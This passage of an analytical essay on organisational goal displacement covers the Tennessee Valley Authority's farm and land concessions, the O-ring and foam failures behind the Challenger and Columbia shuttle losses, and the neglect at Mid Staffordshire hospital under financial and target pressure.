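The grass roots doctrine made cooperation with local institutions an aim in itself, so the Authority did better by its own standard the more it conceded. Delegating the farm programme to the colleges therefore counted as an achievement. So did keeping the Soil Conservation Service out, since a federal agency with its own field staff would have bypassed local institutions. Even buying less land could pass as respect for local wishes. As a result, the Authority largely avoided having to explain, as most organisations would, why it had given up part of its purpose.

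The word "local" obscured whom the Authority worked with. A sharecropper was as local as the president of the state university, but he had no institution for the Authority to sign an agreement with. When officials said they were working with the people of the valley, they usually meant people who had already organised, and these tended to own land. Selznick argued that such doctrines survive partly because nobody examines their key terms closely. A vague idea of "the people" let staff with very different views feel that they belonged to the same cause.

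The partners' assessments did not correct the picture. In 1939 the colleges appraised their own relations with the Authority in Ball's *Study of the work of the land-grant colleges in the Tennessee Valley*, and one of its topics was the "mutual advantages" of federal and state cooperation. Both parties to an agreement can benefit while somebody outside it loses, so an appraisal of their relationship is the wrong place to look for that loss.

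The number of agreements with local bodies could not show whether the programme reached poor farmers, since it would have risen either way. A table of who received fertiliser, by size of farm and by whether the farmer owned or rented, would have been far more informative, especially alongside a census of all the farms in the county. The Authority's farm staff limited their dealings with the agencies that had the strongest motive to ask for such a table.

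Selznick noticed the gap because the Authority, to its credit, gave him access, and he could compare its doctrine with its files and with what officials told him. An outsider who had only its published reports would have read about 700 partnerships and had little reason to doubt them.

### Gouldner's objection

The best-known criticism of the book comes from Gouldner (1955). *Metaphysical Pathos and the Theory of Bureaucracy* argues that much writing on large organisations, including Selznick's and Michels's, is more pessimistic than the evidence requires. "Metaphysical pathos" is the feeling a theory gives its readers, which can make them accept it for reasons other than its truth. Gouldner argues that Selznick studied the constraints that defeat democratic aims and neglected the conditions that help people achieve them. He compares such social scientists to morticians eager to bury other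 people's hopes. He adds that if oligarchy keeps destroying democracy, people must keep rebuilding it, and that their persistence also needs explaining.

This complaint about Selznick's choice of case is fair, because one case in which an ideal gave way cannot show how often ideals give way. The Authority also provides a contrary example, since its directors refused year after year to give Senator McKellar, one of the most powerful politicians in the region, the jobs he wanted. A theory of why they yielded to the Farm Bureau should also explain why they could resist McKellar.

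But this objection does not affect the findings about the farm programme. A pessimistic author can still be right about whether the Authority shut out the Farm Security Administration in the 1930s and 1940s. Selznick was also less fatalistic than Gouldner suggests. In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), he made protecting an institution's purpose against this kind of pressure a central task of leaders, which he would hardly have done if he thought they were bound to fail.

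Betz mentions another common charge, that Selznick "reified" organisations by writing as if they had needs and characters of their own. A sentence like "The Authority needed support" does not show who in the Authority wanted this particular support, or who lost out as a result.

### Did the Authority have a policy to lose?

In *Power Plays*, the sociologist Richard Colignon reanalyses the Authority's early years and centres on that question. He explains the result by conflict within the New Deal, networks of policy-makers and the domination of some groups by others, whereas Selznick had emphasised how an organisation adapts to its surroundings. On an account of this kind, one of a number of rival groups won control of agriculture, rather than a unified Authority first holding a policy and then trading it away.

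The dates support this account, at least for the farm programme. Harcourt Morgan took charge of agriculture within two months of the Act and remained president of the University of Tennessee until 1934, so for a time he served both the Authority and one of the colleges. The colleges had little need to push for influence over the Authority's farm policy, because one of their own presidents was writing it from the start. Roosevelt's choice of directors may have shaped that policy more than any later bargain did.

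Selznick's explanation works better for land, where the Authority did have a policy, acted on it at Norris and then retreated. But the retreat was limited. According to a land policy that TVA published much later, it acquired about 1.3 million acres in all, of which its reservoirs cover about 470,000. It had transferred or sold some 508,000 acres, most of them to other public agencies for public uses, and still owned 293,000. These figures imply that roughly two-thirds or more of the land above the water stayed in public hands. "Reversal" therefore seems too strong a word for the whole system, although the figures do not show how much more land the Authority would have bought if the planners had won.

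It is also unclear which purpose the farm programme betrayed. The Act's title mentioned agricultural development but did not single out tenants or the poor. Harcourt Morgan could have said, apparently in good faith, that better soil on commercial farms was agricultural development. His critics judged the Authority by the wider aims of the New Deal and by a passage elsewhere in the Act about the "economic and social" well-being of the valley's people. Their case is strongest against the grass roots doctrine, because the Authority itself claimed to be democratic but left out many of the valley's people.

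### The price of survival

Defenders of the Authority can accept most of Selznick's findings and still argue that the concessions were worth it. They may say that without rural allies, the Authority would have collapsed in its first decade and helped nobody.

The danger was real. According to *Tennessee Valley Authority 1933-1939*, a judge halted the Authority's power programme with a temporary injunction in December 1936, and in March 1938 Roosevelt removed Arthur Morgan after years of fighting among the directors. The main contest with the private companies ended only in August 1939, when the Authority bought the Tennessee Electric Power Company for $78 million.

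However, farm allies could help with only some of these dangers. They could lobby Congress over money and powers, but they could not decide a lawsuit, and the Supreme Court's dismissal of the companies' case forced the sale. They had nothing to do with the quarrel on the board, except that Harcourt Morgan was on the winning side. The defence is therefore plausible for threats from Congress but weak for those from the courts. The refusal to McKellar suggests that the Authority could survive saying no to a powerful southerner, though perhaps it could do so because the farm lobby was friendly.

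Selznick described how the valley's established interests reshaped the Authority, but the Authority's survival may also have changed the valley's voters over a longer period. He did his fieldwork within ten years of the Act, too early to see such an effect. In *Creating a Constituency for Liberalism*, Caughey and Chatfield (2022) argue that the Authority changed the politics of its region, and open with a congressman's remark from 1963 that "TVA Southerners" voted with northern Democrats. In a later draft, Caughey and Chatfield (2025) find from a case study of Florence, Alabama, that the political effects took time to develop fully.

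If so, that is a good argument for having preserved the Authority, but it doesn't show that every concession was necessary. The directors might have kept the colleges' support and still insisted that a fixed share of the fertiliser go to tenants, or that the Black colleges take part. Anyone defending the directors would have to show that these demands would have turned the Farm Bureau against the Authority. The tenants bore much of the harm from the alliance and had no say in whether it was worth it.

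## NASA and the loss of two space shuttles

The TVA gave way to outside allies on farming and land. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), the American civilian space agency, let its safety standards slip with much less outside prompting, through reviews its own engineers and contractors carried out before each flight. It lost two space shuttles, Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, each with seven people on board.

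The shuttle was a reusable spacecraft that carried crews and satellites into orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) recounts that the shuttle became "operational" in 1982 and that President Reagan set a goal of "routine access to space". The measure of success was how many flights NASA completed and how often it could launch. By the start of 1986 it had launched 24 flights and brought every crew home. But NASA also aimed to keep its crews safe, and its engineering requirements specified what safety meant for each part of the vehicle. Few organisations state an official goal so exactly, so NASA's departures from it are unusually easy to trace.

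### The O-rings

Two large solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the ground. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in segments, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first, and putty to keep hot gas away from them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

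The first sign of trouble came in 1977, when engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The pressure should have closed the joints more tightly, but it opened them. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. He then wrote two memos for his branch chief to sign, one warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either.

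The shuttle first flew in April 1981, and the damage began on its second flight.

| Date | What engineers found | Why the shuttle flew again |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
| December 1982 | Tests showed the backup ring might not seal once a joint opened, so Marshall reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup | NASA waived its rule requiring a backup, and managers expected the second ring to work in all but the worst cases |
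| February 1984 | Two joints had eroded on one flight | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, with the rings at 53°F, soot passed primary rings and heat reached a backup ring | Marshall told headquarters that limited exposure and the backup ring made the risk acceptable |
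| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and its backup eroded too | Marshall blamed an inadequate leak test and raised the test pressure |
| October 1985 | Soot had passed the primary rings in two joints at 75°F | Nobody mentioned it at the next top-level review |

In early 1985 managers were relying on a backup ring that NASA had officially stopped relying on two years before. Officials also claimed "a safety factor of three" because erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed. The physicist Richard Feynman objected to this claim in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for any crack. Nobody had designed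 the rings to erode, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others.

The nozzle O-ring of April 1985 eroded by nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the calculation assumed the ring had sealed, and this one had not. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that the result should also have cast doubt on the analysis of the joints between booster segments. Mulloy answered that the higher test pressure ensured that every ring could seal.

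That test was itself causing damage. To check the rings, technicians pumped air into the space between them, and the air could blow holes in the putty. When the motor fired, the holes directed jets of hot gas at the rings. After technicians raised the pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle-ring problems rose from 12% to 56%, and at 200 pounds it reached 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew about the holes but kept the higher pressure, because at lower pressure the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing.

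In July 1985 Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle. Under its own definition, Marshall had to fix such a problem before the next launch or show that it would not recur. But Mulloy reviewed the data and waived the constraint for six flights in a row. In December a Thiokol manager proposed closing the problem, although his colleagues were still working on it. He told the Commission that he had done so because he was asked to.

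Mulloy testified that Marshall's problem-tracking staff then mistakenly recorded the problem as closed, and that this kept the constraint out of Challenger's readiness review. This is hard to accept as a full explanation because the top-level review took place on 15 January 1986, and the entry declaring the problem closed is dated 23 January. An earlier entry recorded only that Marshall had received Thiokol's request.

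### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers had tested how well a compressed ring springs back to fill a widening gap. At 100°F it stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes. In a booster, the rings have to seal within a fraction of a second.

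The Rogers Commission reconstructed that evening's teleconference from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy later said he had argued that NASA had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints, and that with this one it might not launch until April. Somebody pointed out that soot had also passed the rings at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who argued strongly for delay, replied that the cold flight had left far more soot, but he could not quantify the danger.

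Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol returned with a recommendation to launch. Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready, but that night he had been trying to prove that it would fail, and he could not.

Challenger lifted off with its joints at about 31°F and broke apart 73 seconds later. The Rogers Commission traced the loss to the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster.

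The flight records already contained better evidence about temperature than anyone presented on the call. Participants had compared only the flights with damaged rings, which took place at 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. When the Commission added the flights without damage, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only 3 of 20 at 66°F or above. These counts match its table for the joints between booster segments, which lists one of the 20 warmer flights as unknown because its boosters sank. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data.

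The cold still seems to matter even when the leak test is taken into account. The test is a possible alternative explanation for the damage, because all four cold flights came after technicians had raised the test pressure in these joints to 200 pounds. Among the 15 flights after that change, all four cold ones had damage, compared with 2 of the 11 warmer ones.

### Did the managers know better?

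The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger case expecting to find that managers had broken rules to keep to a schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded that they had largely followed the rules. She attributed the launch decision to what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a safety standard because none has yet ended in disaster. People writing about AI developers have since borrowed the term.

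The process begins with a signal the design did not allow for, such as a scorched ring. Engineers review it, often carefully, and managers accept the risk. When the flight goes well, the scorched ring becomes part of the experience against which they judge later damage, so only worse damage stands out. Mulloy described the reviews to the Commission in much these terms, saying that a launch constraint meant checking whether the latest damage was "within our experience base".

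In Vaughan's account, managers and most engineers believed that they had good technical reasons to fly. It would have been knowing misconduct if they had believed that the flight was too dangerous, or that a rule forbade it, and gone ahead anyway. The people Vaughan describes are more like Merton's officials, with their excessive devotion to rules, than like a manager who gambles with lives to meet a deadline.

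Several engineers disagreed. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that a failed joint could cause "loss of human life". Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. When a member of the Commission asked him whether the gradual acceptance of damage had left him feeling distressed or betrayed, he said yes. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission as finding that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous.

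The words in brackets make a large difference, because a manager who should have known may simply have stopped noticing, as Vaughan's theory predicts. To show that the managers did know, a critic needs evidence that they privately thought the flights too dangerous, and for most of the period the record suggests that they thought them safe enough. In January 1985 Mulloy ordered a review of every case of erosion. In August, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed history of the damage and still concluded that it was safe to fly. Even Boisjoly testified that data on the first fraction of a second after ignition had made him comfortable with flying in normal conditions.

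Normalisation explains the years of acceptance well, but the decisions made on the night before the launch are harder to defend. Such cold was new, and the people who knew the joint best had objected before their managers overruled them. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy told Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, that bad weather at sea might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the argument about the O-rings, and normalisation does not excuse that omission. He said that the weather exceeded a written launch criterion, whereas there was none for joint temperature, and that his own level of management had settled the dispute with Thiokol. This could be an excuse, or he may have followed the reporting rules so literally that he failed to ask what Aldrich would want to know.

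Vaughan's theory also needs a way to distinguish wrongly accepting a departure from the design from ordinary engineering. All complex machines depart from their designs, and an agency could never fly if it stopped for every surprise. A reasonable test is whether engineers understand the cause and have said in advance what result would change their minds. Thiokol's maximum of 0.090 inches could have served as such a limit, but when a ring lost 0.171 inches, managers explained the result and kept flying.

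### What 24 good flights could show

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. One reason managers gave for their confidence was the past success of human spaceflight. The shuttle's own record gave little support for that confidence.

Suppose that every flight carries the same independent risk of loss, *p*. The probability of 24 flights without a loss is then (1 − *p*)^24. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

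*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

Such a clean record would have been quite unlikely if the risk were above 11.7%, but the record could not rule out any lower risk with this confidence. The same calculation for the 87 successful flights between the two accidents gives a limit of 3.4%.

| Estimate of the risk of losing a shuttle | Per flight | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management, before Challenger | 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 |
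| Working engineers | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Upper bound after 24 successes | 11.7% | 1 in 9 |
| Upper bound after 87 successes | 3.4% | 1 in 30 |
| Final record, 2 losses in 135 flights | 1.5% | 1 in 68 |

The shuttle's final record of two losses in 135 flights is close to the engineers' figure. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two shuttles was 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it was about one in a million.

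The 24 successes before the accident could do little to settle the disagreement, because they had a 79% probability if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought the two estimates equally likely before the first flight should have been only 56% confident in the managers' figure after the 24th. To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 consecutive successes, or a launch every day for some 820 years.

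Even the bound of 11.7% was too optimistic for Challenger's last flight, because it applies only to flights like the earlier ones, and none of those 24 had flown with its joints below 53°F. Counting only safe landings also ignores the damage to the rings on earlier flights, which was evidence of risk.

People still find such records persuasive. Levitt and March's *Organizational Learning* (1988) uses the term "superstitious learning" to describe what happens when an organisation feels it has learned from experience but has misread how its actions affected the results. For example, a manager whose crew gets home safely despite a scorched O-ring may credit the analysis when warm weather was the reason.

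Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested the effect of near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. In one experiment, participants judged a manager who made the same decisions on a spacecraft project in every version of the scenario, while the outcome varied. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure. In another, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through hazardous weather. Those who learned that earlier drives in such weather had ended well were more willing to drive on, although they had the same information about the odds of damage. The choices were hypothetical and no lives were at stake, but the pattern resembles what happened with the O-rings.

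In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai used the histories of organisations around the world that launched rockets into orbit to estimate how past successes and failures related to the chance that the next launch would fail. Experience of failure improved later performance more than experience of success did, and its benefit faded more slowly. The study cannot fully separate learning from everything else that follows a failure, such as the extra money, pause in launches and redesign that NASA had after Challenger.

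### The foam

The shuttle's external tank carried liquid hydrogen and oxygen, kept cold by a layer of foam. NASA's requirements allowed no debris from the tank's critical zone during launch, apart from normal surface wear caused by heat. The orbiter, the part that carried the crew, had heat-resistant tiles so delicate that light pressure from a thumbnail could mark them. After the first flight in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles.

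According to the Los Angeles Times (2003), a study done while NASA was still developing the shuttle warned that pieces of foam weighing up to 2.5 pounds could break off the bipod, the fitting that joined the tank to the orbiter, and damage the tiles.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found foam loss in photographs from 65 of the 79 missions with available images. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. Some of the largest pieces of foam came from a foam ramp on the left side of the bipod. This ramp shed foam on at least 7 of the 72 flights with good enough pictures.

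The ramp first lost foam in 1983. NASA repaired the orbiter's tiles and closed the problem without recording any fix for the cause. In 1990 engineers made small holes in the nearby foam because they thought trapped gas was forcing pieces off. In June 1992 a piece about 26 inches long came away, and the orbiter returned with the largest area of tile damage so far. One NASA office classified the damage as an accepted risk, and another decided that foam loss was not a safety issue. Nobody noticed the next two cases, in October 1992 and 1994, until the Board asked NASA to review its pictures again. In October 2002 a piece from the ramp hit the ring that attached a booster to the tank, and NASA continued to fly the shuttle.

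By then NASA treated foam strikes as "in-family", its term for a reportable problem that it had already experienced, analysed and understood. But the first finding on foam in Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* is that NASA did not fully understand why the foam came off.

The number of safe flights was misleading here too. More than 100 shuttle flights had survived some foam loss, but managers knew of only four that had survived losing a piece of the left ramp. By the same calculation as before, four successes give an upper bound of 53% on the chance that such a loss would destroy an orbiter. Ramps on other flights had probably shed foam out of sight of the cameras, but nobody could learn from those losses without knowing about them.

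On 16 January 2003 Columbia lost foam from the same ramp 81.7 seconds after launch. The foam breached the front edge of the left wing, according to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*. Engineers raised concerns during the mission, but managers believed foam could not seriously harm the orbiter and wanted to keep to the schedule. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February. The managers had assumed nothing could be done even if the damage was serious, but the Board later described a rescue and repair plan that might have saved the crew.

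### Why the reforms did not prevent the second accident

NASA spent 32 months redesigning and requalifying the boosters before it flew again, and the joints never destroyed another shuttle. It did much less to change how it judged other problems, such as foam. During the investigation, Aldrich had told the Rogers Commission about large pieces of foam hitting an orbiter, as an example of how well the programme managed risk. Feynman looked for the boosters' weaknesses in other parts of the shuttle, and found similarly loosened standards for cracked turbine blades in the main engines. He noted that nobody had studied the orbiter or the external tank in this way.

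The Commission had also recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office but withheld that authority, and each spaceflight centre kept a safety organisation that reported to the centre's director. Safety staff therefore still depended on the people whose launches they might need to stop. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later criticised the silence of the programme's safety processes and found that staff had tolerated foam problems without sufficient engineering justification.

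The shuttle's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA cut staff, handed some safety oversight to contractors and tied launch dates to the assembly of the International Space Station. It no longer described the shuttle as operational in the way an airliner is, but still planned as though the shuttle could fly on almost any date it chose. Delays showed up on the schedule immediately, while failing to investigate a foam strike usually had no consequences that year.

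NASA did not set its own budget. In *History As Cause*, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board said that NASA had not created all of its constraints itself and held the White House and Congress partly responsible. But NASA chose to pursue an ambitious programme with the money it had. In September 2001 one of its senior officials testified that the shuttle's risk had fallen by more than a factor of five.

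The flight record was too short to confirm that the shuttle had become safer. NASA lost one shuttle in the first 25 flights and another in the next 88. Even if the risk had never changed, there was about a 40% chance that, with two losses in 113 flights, at least one would fall in the first 25. The redesigned joints probably did make the shuttle safer, but the evidence for this comes from the engineering, not the number of safe landings.

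After the loss of Columbia, NASA removed the bipod ramps, the Return to Flight Task Group reported. When Discovery made the next shuttle flight, in 2005, foam came off where the ramp had been. Engineers told Flight International that the pieces were smaller than the one that hit Columbia, but large enough to have destroyed Discovery.

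## Mid Staffordshire hospital trust

The board of Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands, knew little about the neglect of patients there between 2005 and 2008, whereas NASA's engineers had reported scorched O-rings and missing foam to the people who approved the next launch. The outside bodies that oversaw the hospital often relied on what the board told them. In February 2008, while the neglect continued, the trust that ran the hospital gained foundation status, an official mark of good management.

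Trusts are the local public bodies that run hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS), which is funded from taxes and treats most patients for free. Mid Staffordshire had two hospitals and about 3,000 staff, and served about 320,000 people. Nobody disputed its purpose, and its board claimed that patient safety was its top priority.

### Savings, targets and foundation status

A foundation trust stays in the NHS but is free from central government control. It can keep any surplus and borrow to invest. Mid Staffordshire decided to apply for this status when all trusts also had to stabilise their finances.

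According to the Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009), the trust set out in 2006–07 to save £10 million, about 8% of its turnover, and cut more than 150 posts to do it. Managers said they wanted to protect clinical staff, but the trust already had comparatively few nurses, and their number fell significantly. Between 2005 and 2008 the trust also closed more than 100 beds, 18% of the total. It declared a surplus for 2006–07 but did not try to fix its shortage of nurses.

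The government also expected accident and emergency (A&E) departments to see every patient and move them on within four hours. Stafford's department had too few nurses to assess people on arrival, so receptionists with no clinical training did it. Doctors left seriously ill patients to treat people with minor ailments who were about to breach the limit. Staff moved other patients to a clinical decision unit to "stop the clock", where nobody was assigned to monitor them.

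Conditions were no better further inside the hospital. Nurses on the emergency assessment unit did not know how to read the heart monitors, which were sometimes switched off. The hospital ran only one emergency surgery list at weekends, so a patient with a broken hip might wait from Friday to Tuesday, going without food or drink for many hours each day. Relatives described unanswered call bells and patients lying in soiled sheets for hours.

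Over the same period the trust's official ratings improved. The Healthcare Commission, then England's quality regulator for health care, rated it "fair" for both quality and use of resources in 2005–06. A year later quality was still "fair", but use of resources had risen to "good". The second assessment also found that the trust fully met the national core standards, though it was "weak" on new national targets. On paper, Mid Staffordshire looked like an ordinary trust that was getting its finances under control, and on 1 February 2008 it became a foundation trust.

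The Commission later judged that the trust's real top priority had been gaining foundation status. This is a familiar kind of goal displacement, since sound finances and good management are supposed to serve patients. The board could choose how to use a surplus, although it could fairly say that it had inherited a poor system of governance and had to balance its books. It agreed to fund the missing nurses only at the end of March 2008, when it knew an investigation was coming.

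### Bad coding or bad care?

The clearest warning came in April 2007. Dr Foster, a company associated with a research unit at Imperial College London, published a guide that gave the trust a hospital standardised mortality ratio of 127 for 2005–06. The ratio compares the number of patients who died with the number one would expect at an average English hospital treating similar people:

ratio = 100 × actual deaths ÷ expected deaths

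Researchers use each hospital's patient records, including age, diagnosis and other illnesses, to calculate its expected deaths. If clerks leave out a patient's diabetes or heart failure, the patient appears healthier than they are. Expected deaths then fall and the ratio rises, even though care hasn't changed.

The trust thought this was the likely explanation and had some evidence for it. Consultants it hired in early 2007 found that it was under-recording patients' other illnesses. An outside audit of 300 episodes of care from that summer found that only 72% of main diagnoses and 60% of secondary ones were coded correctly, which put the trust in the worst quarter nationally. However, three of the four specialties audited were eye care, paediatrics, and ear, nose and throat, in which few patients die. The trust also never showed that correct records would have raised expected deaths by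 27%, the increase needed for coding to explain the whole ratio.

Finding bad coding at a trust does not rule out bad care. Whitfield (2009), in *Data blindness*, describes a trust that became bogged down in disputes about coding while almost wilfully ignoring the evidence in patients' complaints.

Between July 2007 and November 2008, the Healthcare Commission's programme for following up high death rates dealt with 11 separate alerts about the trust, more than the Commission had received about any other hospital. It calculated that the chance of so many alerts all being false was about 1 in 1,000 or less. But if the calculation treated the alerts as independent, it could not rule out the trust's explanation of careless coding, because one coding department's errors could set off many alerts at once.

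Other checks distinguished better between the two explanations. The simplest was the crude death rate, the share of emergency patients who died, with no adjustment for their illnesses. Miscoded diagnoses do not affect this rate, though unusually old or sick patients would raise it. The Healthcare Commission found that it was significantly higher than at other non-specialist hospitals in all three years it examined. The Commission also counted deaths within 30 days of admission, wherever they occurred, in case the trust was merely slow to send dying people home, and found that these were high too.

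The most direct check was to read the patients' notes. The trust's doctors did this and generally concluded that the deaths were predictable and the care sound. The Commission's outside advisers then read the notes of about 30 patients who had died, including eight whose cases the trust had already reviewed. In many of these cases, they found at least one serious gap in care, such as infrequent visits by doctors or no response when a patient got worse. The Commission concluded that the trust's reviews had been neither objective nor robust enough.

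This still does not show how far poor care raised the death rate, because the advisers did not read a matching set of notes from another hospital. A fuller test would have used random samples of patients who died and patients who survived. Outside coders could have recoded both samples and recalculated the ratio, and doctors could have judged the care without knowing which hospital the notes came from. If the ratio had fallen to about 100 and the care had looked normal, the trust would have been right about coding.

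### Who was watching the wards

The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) mainly blamed the trust's board and also asked why so many other organisations had missed the neglect. Most of them had looked at something other than the care patients received.

| Body | What it mainly looked at | What it missed or left to others |
|---|---|---|
| The trust's board | Finances and summary reports on performance | Any figures on clinical outcomes before April 2007 |
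| South Staffordshire Primary Care Trust, which paid for most of the care | Numbers of patients treated, and cost | Quality, for which it relied partly on the Healthcare Commission's ratings |
| West Midlands Strategic Health Authority, the regional overseer | Performance agreements and the trust's assurances | Whether the trust was investigating its death rate properly |
| Monitor, the foundation trust regulator | Whether the trust met the criteria for foundation status | The annual rating of care, which was the Healthcare Commission's job |
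| Healthcare Commission, the quality regulator | Trusts' assessments of themselves, checked against statistics | What a visit to the wards would have shown |

Several of these bodies were in effect relying on one another, and much of their information came from the trust. The primary care trust used the Commission's ratings, which drew on the trust's own declaration that it met the national standards. The regional authority accepted the trust's word that it was looking into the deaths. Because these favourable opinions rested largely on the trust's account of itself, several of them together were not much better evidence than one.

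Patients and relatives had complained in detail about missed meals, missed medicines and dirty bedding, but the reports that reached the board sorted these complaints into categories such as "communication" and "quality of care". A director could read the totals without learning that patients were going unfed. After the board received the mortality ratio, it discussed the figure only in private.

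Useful evidence existed outside the trust. In a 2006 survey, 27% of the trust's staff said they would be happy to be treated there, compared with 42% of staff nationally. In the Commission's own 2007 survey of hospital inpatients, the trust was in the worst fifth for 39 of 62 questions, including whether patients felt that staff treated them with respect. Neither survey could prove neglect, but both were based on answers from people who had seen the wards, unlike the assurances and financial reports.

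Monitor approved the trust for foundation status about six months after the Commission had first written to it about a mortality alert. The public inquiry attributed the failure partly to poor communication between agencies and to each agency's assumption that another was responsible for stepping in.

In October 2008, the Commission published a rating of "good" for the trust's quality of services in 2007–08, based largely on the trust's own assessment. That same month, the Commission finished investigating the trust for poor care. It said on its website that it would review the rating.

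### How patients' relatives forced an inquiry

The public inquiry gave some of the credit for uncovering the truth to the mortality figures, but most of it to "a very determined group of patients and those close to them". Julie Bailey and the campaign group Cure the NHS kept complaining when the trust's answers did not satisfy them. Local people's concerns and the trust's weak replies about its death rate led the Commission to open a full investigation in spring 2008. The primary care trust also began to act once it learned of the campaigners' concerns.

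After the Commission announced its investigation, 103 patients and relatives contacted it, and 99 of them criticised the trust or reported a poor experience there. The Commission acknowledged that they were not a representative sample, since people with a grievance are more likely to get in touch. It gave the accounts weight because they matched what its staff found in case notes, interviews and visits.

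The Commission reported in March 2009. By then the chairman and chief executive had left, and Monitor had used its powers on 3 March to appoint an interim chair. In July the government asked Robert Francis, a barrister, to chair an inquiry that would hear from the people who had suffered at Stafford and consider what had gone wrong inside the trust. Its terms did not cover the regulators. Family witnesses thought this left out an essential question, and Francis agreed. His first report, in February 2010, recommended a second inquiry into the wider system.

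A new government ordered a full public inquiry in June 2010. The Health Foundation's *'The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry' final report* notes that the inquiry reported in February 2013 and made 290 recommendations. Francis described a culture of "doing the system's business" instead of the patients', in which officials gave good news about a service more weight than signs of trouble. He said that financial balance, foundation status and targets for access to treatment had taken priority over acceptable care.

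### The disputed number of deaths

The best-known figure about Stafford, that between 400 and 1,200 more people died over three years than would have been expected, is also one of the least secure. It appears in Irwin Mitchell's *Shocking NHS trust condemned*, a law firm's account of the Commission's findings, but neither the summary of the Commission's report nor its chapter on mortality gives such a total. Full Fact's *First, do no harm* (2013) later made a stronger claim, referring to failings that "resulted in up to 1200 deaths".

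Saying that a hospital had "more than expected" deaths is different from saying that poor care "resulted in" them. The excess is the number of actual deaths minus the number a formula predicts, and it depends heavily on how well the hospital recorded its patients' illnesses. If a hospital has 127 deaths and the formula predicts 100, the excess is 27. If better recording raises the prediction by 10%, to 110, the excess falls by more than a third, to 17. Palliative care creates a similar problem, which the public inquiry also examined. A patient admitted to die comfortably will probably die however good the care is, so the result depends on whether the hospital records the reason for admission and whether the formula allows for it.

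The subtraction cannot identify which patients would have lived, either. The Commission said its statistics did not explain why the death rate was high. The figure could also undercount avoidable deaths, because it compares Stafford with other hospitals, where some deaths were presumably avoidable too. The case against the trust does not depend on the number, because leaving patients unwashed and in pain was a failure of care even when they survived.

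### Measures that become targets

Two "laws" of social science predict trouble of this kind. Goodhart's law is that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control, because people change their behaviour. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about attempts to control inflation through the money supply. Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more weight officials put on a social indicator, the more it will distort the work it is meant to monitor.

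A short stay in A&E normally suggests that a department has enough staff. Once staff at Stafford began moving patients to the clinical decision unit to stop the clock, a short stay was no longer good evidence of that, as Goodhart's law predicts. The patients were also worse off than if they had stayed where somebody could watch them, which is Campbell's point.

*What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined how far this happened across England. From 2001 the government gave every NHS trust an annual score of up to three stars, based on about 50 targets, a few of which counted most. It published the scores, and managers of low-scoring trusts risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood called the system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet production quotas.

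| Target | Reported improvement | Evidence of gaming or error |
|---|---|---|
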